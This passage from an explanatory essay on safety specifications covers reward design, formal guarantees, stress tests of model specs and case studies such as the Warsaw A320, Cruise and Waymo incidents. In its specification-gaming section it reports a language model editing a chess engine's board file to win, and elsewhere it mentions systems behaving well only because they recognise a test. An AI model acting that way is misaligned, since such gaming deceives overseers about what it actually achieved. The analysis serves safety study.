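Suppose that crossing the unseen terrain saves 2 points compared with a detour, and has an even chance of costing 10 points or nothing. The answer depends on how the robot uses the probabilities:

| Way of deciding | Value of crossing | Value of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the written reward literally | +2 | 0 | Cross |
| Use the expected value | 2 − ½ × 10 = −3 | 0 | Detour |
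| Assume the worst case | 2 − 10 = −8 | 0 | Detour |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case. They point out that maximising expected value is the same as planning with a single average reward, which discards the uncertainty the robot has just worked out. Both cautious methods choose the detour here, but they differ when the danger is less likely. If the chance of losing 10 points is 10%, crossing has an expected value of +1, so the second robot crosses. The worst case is still −8, so the third robot won't cross unless it has ruled out the loss.

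A robot that always assumes the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a robot will make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer. In this example, a robot that knew the answer would cross half the time and gain 2 points each time, for an average of 1, while the cautious robots always get 0. Asking Alice is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the robot's score by less than 1 point.

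They tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. The method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate signal for each kind of terrain, and it worked nearly as well when the robot had only raw sensor readings and nothing that identified lava. It did much worse when a classifier had first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The method then had to find a reward that explained good behaviour on the classified squares and also work out how uncertain that reward was, and finding the reward is considerably easier with raw readings. A warehouse robot whose detector gave it only the labels "person", "shelf" and "floor" might face the same difficulty.

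The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the right one, and it treats the designer's mistakes as random rather than systematic. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps the assumption that the written reward works well in the training environment. If Alice's reward already causes bad behaviour there and she hasn't noticed, the robot will treat that behaviour as evidence of what she wants.

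Interpreting every rule this way would be risky. A robot that treated its speed limit as evidence of what the foreman wanted might conclude that he did not mean it to apply in an empty aisle. A team would do better to let the robot interpret its reward but enforce the hard limits as written.

### Formal guarantees and the problem of "harm"

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees of safety, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. They use "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider do, to mean any important requirement.

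They argue mainly that testing can't give enough confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A million miles of safe driving is evidence about the next million only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to automated cars. A system might also behave well because it recognises the test. They compare today's AI with the bridges of the 1870s, when engineers didn't yet have the theory to design them properly. About a quarter of those bridges collapsed within a decade.

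They rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column below adds where the words in each kind get their meaning:

| Level | Specification | Source of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | The judges |
| 2 | Natural-language text, interpreted by a black-box AI system | The interpreting system |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | The authors |
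| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks for some human concepts | Training data, for those concepts |
| 5 | Components that AI writes and people audit | The authors and auditors |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | The authors |
| 7 | A complete statement of everything people might want in every context | The authors |

A rule about people that relies on a trained detector belongs to level 4, although it looks like level 3. Level 4 ranks higher because it can cover more of what people care about, but its proofs hold only relative to the learned terms.

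Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that nobody has an adequate formula for "harm". Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way of reading beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases. A measurable proxy, such as the number of complaints, may track harm in normal use but stop doing so once a system optimises it.

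They offer several replies. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm based on causation, and engineers can often define harm for one setting without a general definition. A specification can also be stricter than necessary, forbidding some safe behaviour so that anything satisfying it is safe. Some valuable guarantees don't require a definition of harm at all. A DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens requires only a list of them, and a computer that provably admits only people with the right credentials requires no such list.

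The last of these is the most convincing, but it works because the tasks were chosen to avoid the difficulty. Someone still has to decide which pathogens belong on the list. Strict specifications have the same problem as in the example of the 0.3 m/s robot, since a chatbot could satisfy a sufficiently cautious rule by refusing to answer.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what a system should do. That other approaches share the problem doesn't show that anyone can solve it, and a developer who claims only to have tested a system depends less on the formula than one who claims a proof. More constructively, they hope that AI systems will help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates differ. This resembles showing the foreman behaviours that separate two versions of a rule, and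 it works only if someone with the right knowledge judges the cases.

They answer the complaint that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans only in a world predictable enough to model. That may be so, but a model inside a neural network is of little use to a verifier if nobody can extract or read it.

### Safeguarded AI after its change of direction

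The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, built a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI around these ideas, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" whose safety others could verify.

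The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised machine learning because he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without it. His successor, Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026, which moves that money into open-source tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

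The programme also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight funded projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call from ARIA offers £20 million to three to six teams that build security software with machine-checked proofs. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the next deadline for proposals is 31 October 2026, and a separate "red team" will attack each verified system. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

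Cybersecurity suits short formulas well because whether a firewall lets a forbidden packet through does not depend on training data. But ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of better defences, so ARIA was not conceding that "harm" can't be formalised.

Writing the right specification remains a problem, and Ammann expects it to matter more as AI systems take over the proving. People will then have to place most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore funding tools that help stakeholders express what they know, including tacit knowledge, and that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. The programme also lists how to combine the preferences of people who disagree about acceptable risk as an open problem.

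### Long written rules for language models

Developers of language models mostly write long documents instead, called constitutions or model specifications, which describe in ordinary language how a model should behave and are used to guide its training. In the ranking above this is level 2, because another AI system often interprets the text when it scores the model's answers. A long document can cover honesty, tact and many other things that no short formula captures. It can also contradict itself, and a solver cannot check it for conflicts unless its words have fixed meanings.

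Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts by experiment. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request for each pair that put the two values in conflict. In one example, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. They then tripled the number of requests by adding two versions of each, one favouring each value, and more than 410,000 requests remained after filtering.

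Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever of the two values divided the models more. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six answers score 6 and six score 3. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 divided most of the models.

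The next step was to find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in a specification. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's, the only detailed one available to the public at the time. Three models from different companies judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with it, and the majority decided. An answer that the judges found ambiguous counted as a failure. Each column below covers 1,000 requests:

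| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row matters most. If five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, there may be no answer that the rules allow. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, all five failed on 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most. Reading through such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other and wording with more than one plausible interpretation.

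The numbers alone don't prove that the document is at fault. Five models from one company may all break a clear rule because they share a bad habit from training. The result also depends on the judges, any two of whom agreed only about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If an answer fails when any one judge objects, rather than a majority, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues see the judges' disagreement as useful evidence because it shows where the wording needs a definition or an example.

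A stress test covers only the requests someone generates, so it can find conflicts but can't show that none remain. Repairing the text also doesn't remove the risk of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a different goal that also fits the training examples.

A developer can use both kinds of rule. "Never spend more than £50 without the user's approval" has terms that ordinary software can check, so a payment system can enforce it whatever the model has learned. "Don't mislead the user" has to stay in the written document, where its meaning depends on the person or model interpreting it.

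## How specification errors arise and how they show

A specification error is a mistake in the statement of what a system should do, so an investigator who looks only for a broken part will miss it. These errors enter at different stages of the work and leave different signs:

| Where the error enters | Documented case | How it showed | Check that could have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domain assumption is false | Warsaw, 1993: computers treated an airliner on a wet runway as if it were still flying | The pilot braked and nothing happened | Ask pilots when an aircraft can be on the runway with little weight on its wheels |
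| Nobody planned for a situation | San Francisco, 2023: a robotaxi pulled over with a person underneath | A manoeuvre meant to reduce risk injured someone | Ask when it would be harmful to move after a crash |
| The proxy is poor | A fire-water alarm that measured pressure | The alarm stayed silent with the supply shut off | Close the valve and see whether the alarm sounds |
| The formula says something else | An engine rule that meant "always" but said "eventually" | No recording could break the rule | Try the formula on a recording that experts call bad |
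| The training objective rewards the wrong thing | Published rewards for self-driving cars | The reward favours frequent crashes over staying parked | Calculate how many crashes the reward tolerates |
| The world changes | Austin, 2025: robotaxis drove past school buses after a software update | Violations increased after the update | Rerun old scenarios after every update |

One accident can involve several of these errors. Which of them appears in the statistics depends on how the investigators assign causes.

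### Counting the causes

A much-quoted count comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is a booklet about failures of industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives its breakdown of 34 incidents by primary cause. The last column follows from the percentages:

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
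|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

According to the trade site IPESearch, HSE assigned causes by the project phase in which the fault was introduced. An incident caused by a bad specification therefore counts as a specification error even if a good maintenance team would have caught the fault. The table also lists only one primary cause per incident, so it can't show how often two faults combined.

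The 34 incidents are not a random sample, because most small failures are never investigated. Even if they were, the sample is so small that the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 29% to 60%. It can't support FMLink's conclusion that about three-fifths of "all control system failures" are built in before operation begins. HSE notes that the analysis has not changed since the first edition in 1995, but considers the findings still valid.

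Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 387 software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She classed 209 of them (54%) as safety-related, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that had allowed the mistake. The safety-related errors came most often from written requirements that differed from what the spacecraft needed and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system.

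Her choice of errors somewhat favours that result. Programmers usually catch coding slips when they test single modules, so fewer survive until the whole system is tested.

Neither set of figures necessarily applies to learned controllers, because the categories become unclear. Suppose a detector misses kneeling pickers because no training scan showed one. One investigator could call this a specification error, since the examples define "person" for the network, while another could call it an implementation error, since the team built the network from those examples. Changes after commissioning are also much more common when a company regularly retrains its system and sends each new version to the whole fleet.

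### An airliner that had not "landed"

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two people died. An airliner slows down using wheel brakes, spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift) and reverse thrust from the engines. Spoilers and reverse thrust can be deadly in flight, so the A320's computers allowed them only when sensors indicated that the aircraft had landed.

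The official report, which the University of Bielefeld has put online, describes what happened next. The right landing gear touched the runway first. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, found that they didn't work and asked the other pilot to help. The spoilers and reversers came on only when the left gear touched down and its shock absorber compressed. The wheel brakes, which needed the wheels to turn at a speed equivalent to 72 knots, started about four seconds later.

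An engineering analysis on the same University of Bielefeld site explains the delay. The aircraft was flying too fast, so its wings still carried much of its weight and the wheels pressed only lightly on the runway. The tyres slid on the water without spinning up, and it took nine seconds for the aircraft to slow enough to compress both main gears. This analysis gives the condition for the brakes as 80% of a computed reference speed instead of 72 knots, but both accounts describe the same mechanism.

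The designers used compressed gear and spinning wheels as evidence of being on the runway. This involves two assumptions:

- If the gear is compressed or the wheels are spinning, the aircraft is on the runway.
- If the aircraft is on the runway, the gear is compressed and the wheels are spinning.

The first prevents the spoilers from rising in flight, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted it. The pilots can brake after every landing only if the second is true. It failed on a flooded runway, where stopping takes longest and losing nine seconds was most dangerous.

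Testing the software against its specification would not have revealed the problem, because the software did what the specification required. A pilot might have revealed it if someone had asked, "Can you be on the runway with hardly any weight on the wheels?" The designers still needed the safeguard, which is there to keep the spoilers from coming out in the air. A lower threshold lets the pilots brake sooner after a light touchdown but makes that failure more likely, so engineers and pilots have to weigh the two dangers together.

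The official report blamed the crew's decisions first and added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes, but it did not describe the accident as a specification error. According to the University of Bielefeld, a later causal analysis by Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin identified fundamental factors that the report mentions but does not list as causes.

### A robotaxi that pulled over with someone underneath

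On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian who had stopped in a crosswalk. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from reports that Cruise had commissioned:

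| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the taxi's lane while the taxi accelerates from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her |
| −2.0 | The taxi loses track of her, apart from brief detections |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
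| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | The taxi detects wheel slip and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi could have avoided touching her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Koopman also questions the acceleration in the first row. California law requires drivers who approach someone in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is necessary for that person's safety. The taxi sped up because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

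The rule behind the pull-over manoeuvre was sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software selected between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here it misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact.

The official record therefore points mainly to perception. The technical analysis that Cruise commissioned found no hardware or software failure. Cruise's recall describes a defect in the collision detection software, and the remedy was a software update. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quoted Cruise's description when it summarised its own investigation.

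Koopman also faults the design, arguing that the taxi should at least have needed a remote operator's permission to move again after it had tracked a pedestrian up to a collision a few feet away and then lost her. It waited a twentieth of a second before moving, though operators connected within five seconds of the impact. In his shorter account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he also says that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

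In SLEEC terms, the pull-over rule lacked the defeater "unless a person may be under the vehicle". The word "may" matters because an exception that applies whenever a pedestrian has disappeared near a collision works even when the software misjudges the side of the impact.

Asking which commands are harmful when given, as hazard analysis does, would have identified this case, but someone has to take the answer seriously. Koopman reports that when staff discussed whether the taxi could have tracked the pedestrian through such a collision, they used phrases such as "insane hypothetical". Firefighters and ambulance crews would probably find the idea of a person trapped under a car less far-fetched.

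Road testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million miles of testing would therefore have had only a 1% to 10% chance of including one.

A more common situation can also lack a suitable response. In May 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo issued a recall because its cars might slow down but not stop on faster roads for a flooded lane they might be unable to cross (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). According to the defect description, the car detects the flooded lane, which suggests a fault in the response more than in the sensors.

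### A silent alarm and a rule that nothing can break

A proxy can work for years before it fails. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes a water supply that a site relied on for firefighting. An alarm would sound if the pressure fell, so that staff could switch to another supply. Someone once shut off the water by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm stayed silent. The sensor measured pressure correctly, but the staff needed to know whether water was available.

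The warehouse could make the same mistake by judging its robot on how rarely it makes an emergency stop. A robot that drives considerately makes few emergency stops, but so does one whose detector misses people. The warehouse can check the measure by creating the bad condition, for example by placing a dummy in the aisle, and seeing whether the measure changes.

Mistakes in formalisation can be just as hard to notice, as with the engine rule that no finite recording could violate. The team can find such a rule by evaluating it on a recording they know is bad.

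### How many crashes does a reward allow?

A reward function can be wrong in all these ways, and it also determines how much benefit outweighs a given harm, even if nobody chose that tradeoff. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues examined this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions and applies them to published research on self-driving cars.

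One check compares a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash, and no trip at all. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 points for a delivery, loses 100 for hitting someone and gets 0 for staying parked. If a trip ends in a collision with probability q, driving and parking are worth the same when

10(1 − q) − 100q = 0, so q = 10/110, or 1 in 11.

With a reward of 10 points and a penalty of 100, the robot scores better by driving than by parking as long as it hits someone on fewer than one trip in 11. If each trip is 60 m long, that is one collision every 660 m. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day could hit about 900 people a day and still score better than a fleet that never moved. The penalty is far too small. To tolerate only one collision in a million trips, the team would need to raise it to about 10 million points.

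Knox and colleagues found that even the most cautious of the driving rewards they could analyse this way would give a favourable score to a driver who crashed far more often than a drunk American teenager. The cars trained on these rewards did not necessarily drive that badly, since a car can learn to avoid crashes even when the penalty is small.

If the penalty for one collision outweighs the reward for a million deliveries, the robot may learn to stay parked, because an untrained robot hits things constantly. The designers will then be tempted to reduce the penalty until the robot moves.

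Such adjustments are normal practice. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues report that 92% of the reinforcement learning experts they surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers also watched experts design rewards for a small simulated world in which an agent has to find food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The agent's goal is to spend as little time hungry as possible.

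The experts tended to rate how good each situation was by itself, but the agent maximises its total score. It seems reasonable, for instance, to give 1 point for each step when the agent is not hungry, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both. Suppose that walking between food and water leaves it free of hunger for 4 steps in every 10, and both hungry and thirsty for the other 6. It then averages 0.4 points a step. If it stays beside the water and never eats, it averages 0.5, so the best plan under these scores is never to eat. The numbers are invented, but the mistake is the one that Booth and colleagues describe.

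The study also found that experts fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm. A reward that worked well with that algorithm could work badly with another, or with the same algorithm with different settings. A team that replaces its training software should therefore check the reward again, even if the task hasn't changed.

#### Specification gaming

A system games its specification when it scores well on the stated objective in a way that the people who wrote it did not want. The hungry agent beside the water is a mild example. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues asked language models to beat a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces, which gave it a winning position, and the engine resigned.

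The instruction to win at chess didn't include "by legal moves", because any chess player would take that for granted. In CoinRun, by contrast, the stated reward was correct, but the agent learned a different goal. The typical sign that an agent is gaming its reward is a score that rises while a separate measure of success stays flat or falls. A team can look for loopholes before training by asking someone to get the highest score they can without doing the task.

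### Why did Waymo's cars drive past school buses?

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Although this rule is unusually clear, Waymo's driverless cars broke it repeatedly in Austin during the 2025–26 school year.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Sometimes a car that had stopped for a school bus calculated that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The feature already existed, but the problem appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do.

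The prediction software is part of the environment in which the rule about priority vehicles operates. When the rule's input changed, the rule began to apply in new situations, although the rule itself stayed the same. There was also an unresolved conflict between two rules. Asking whether a car can be stopped for a school bus and also be in the bus's way would have exposed that conflict before the update.

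Waymo describes the fault as one of specification or design. The remedy stops the software from ranking the duty to clear the way above the duty to stay stopped for the bus. The report does not attribute the fault to perception, and Waymo says the sensors remained fully functional. The report covers 3,067 vehicles and mentions 12 related citations and no collisions.

#### What the school district saw

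None of the school bus drivers had reported the Waymo vehicles' violations. The school district found them by reviewing video from its bus cameras after hearing about a similar case in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. NHTSA had also learned of the Atlanta case from the media (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

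By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Five occurred after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

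Waymo installed the new software gradually between 5 and 17 November, so some of those five cars may not have had it yet. That cannot explain the later violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total was 24. The district's head of transportation said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, stopping and then continuing, and that some did not stop at all.

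Waymo refused to suspend its service during school hours. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers break the rule far more often in total. The district used to record 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and now records just over 7,000. But nobody can compare the rates without knowing how many buses each group meets. A district police official told the Texas Tribune (2026) that "The Waymos were not learning", whereas people tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

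#### More than one cause

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause from the one in the recall. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

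The car sent a remote assistant the right question, whether the bus was displaying its signals, and followed the answer. The system relied on the assumption that an assistant can tell this from a distance, which was false on this occasion. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. A team could test the assumption by showing assistants recorded scenes with known answers and counting the mistakes.

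On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It said most of the reported incidents occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Both statements can be true if the recall remedy failed but Waymo's later changes worked.

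### The semantic gap

In *Mind the gaps* (2020), Simon Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and its explicit specification. They trace this gap to three sources: the complexity and unpredictability of the system's surroundings, the complexity and unpredictability of the system itself, and the growing number of decisions that people hand over to it.

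The Cruise crash illustrates the first source, since a busy street can produce more situations than anyone can list. The school bus violations illustrate the second, because a change to one part of the software altered the effect of a rule in another. The third and least obvious source is common sense that nobody has had to write down for human drivers. A driver who feels a bump after hitting someone will get out and look without a written rule, but someone has to make this a requirement when a machine does the driving.

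The gap between intended and specified behaviour cannot close completely, because people's intentions are partly unspoken and sometimes inconsistent. Burton and colleagues connect this gap to responsibility and liability. If nobody specified the behaviour that caused the harm, it is hard to say who should answer for it.

### Taking an incident back to the stakeholders

After an incident, a team can replay the recording against each part of its safety specification. The machine's specification and the domain assumptions are supposed to imply the requirement, so the parts that failed indicate where the error lies:

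| What the recording shows | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The machine violated its specification | The code, the training or the sensors |
| The machine obeyed, but a domain assumption was false | The assumption, as at Warsaw |
| The machine obeyed and the assumptions were true, but the requirement failed | The argument that was supposed to connect them |
| The requirement held, but someone was harmed or objects | The requirement itself |

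With a trained component, the team has some choice between the first two rows. Cruise could attribute the wrong reading of the impact to a fault in its collision detector or to a false assumption that the detector locates impacts correctly. Either way, the team will improve the detector, but if it sees a false assumption, it will also ask what the car should do when the detector is wrong.

Only the people who know the setting can answer the questions that follow. After the school bus violations, a revised rule might say that a car that has stopped for a school bus must stay still until the signals go off:

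□(stopped_for_bus → (still W signals_off))

The formula uses the weak "until", so a car that waits behind a broken-down bus does not violate it. But it forbids the car from making way for an ambulance. Waymo had reason for its rule about priority vehicles, since even before the 2023 crash, Cruise had come into conflict with San Francisco because its robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. The district, the ambulance service and the police therefore need to decide together whether the car should ever move while children may be crossing, and if so, how far and how slowly. The team then has to check the revised rule for conflicts and replay old incidents against it, because fixing one case can bring back another.

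In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied how the software requirements of seven spacecraft changed after problems in flight. Most changes added a new requirement to deal with a rare event or to compensate for hardware that had failed or reached its limits. To their surprise, few changes corrected a requirement that had been wrong. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, they argue that engineers continue to discover requirements during and after deployment, so a project should plan for this.

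The team also needs a way to tell whether a repair has worked. If violations in Austin had continued at 1.5 a week, there would have been only about a 5% chance of two weeks without one, so the district could have used its cameras to find out within a month. It recorded five more violations in the eight weeks after its November letter, a period that included the winter holidays, so the rate seems to have fallen, but not to zero.

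Counting collisions takes far too long for an event as rare as the Cruise crash. To show with 95% confidence that such a collision happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one. Cruise reported that with its update, the taxi would have stayed still in the October incident. That test is necessary but narrow, because it covers only the version of the event the company already knows about. The team should also test variations of the recording, such as a person at the side or rear of the car, a child, or someone who has fallen off a bicycle, and ask rescue crews which versions they have seen.

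While the team works on the repair, someone has to decide whether the system keeps running. Like parking the warehouse robots at shift change, the district's proposal to suspend the service for about eight hours on school days would have removed most of the risk without waiting for new software. Waymo would also have lost its service at the busiest times of day. The district could demand the suspension but not impose it, so the decision remained with Waymo, whose cars had broken the rule. A team can settle this question in advance by writing into the specification which events suspend operation, who may order the suspension, and what evidence is needed to end it.
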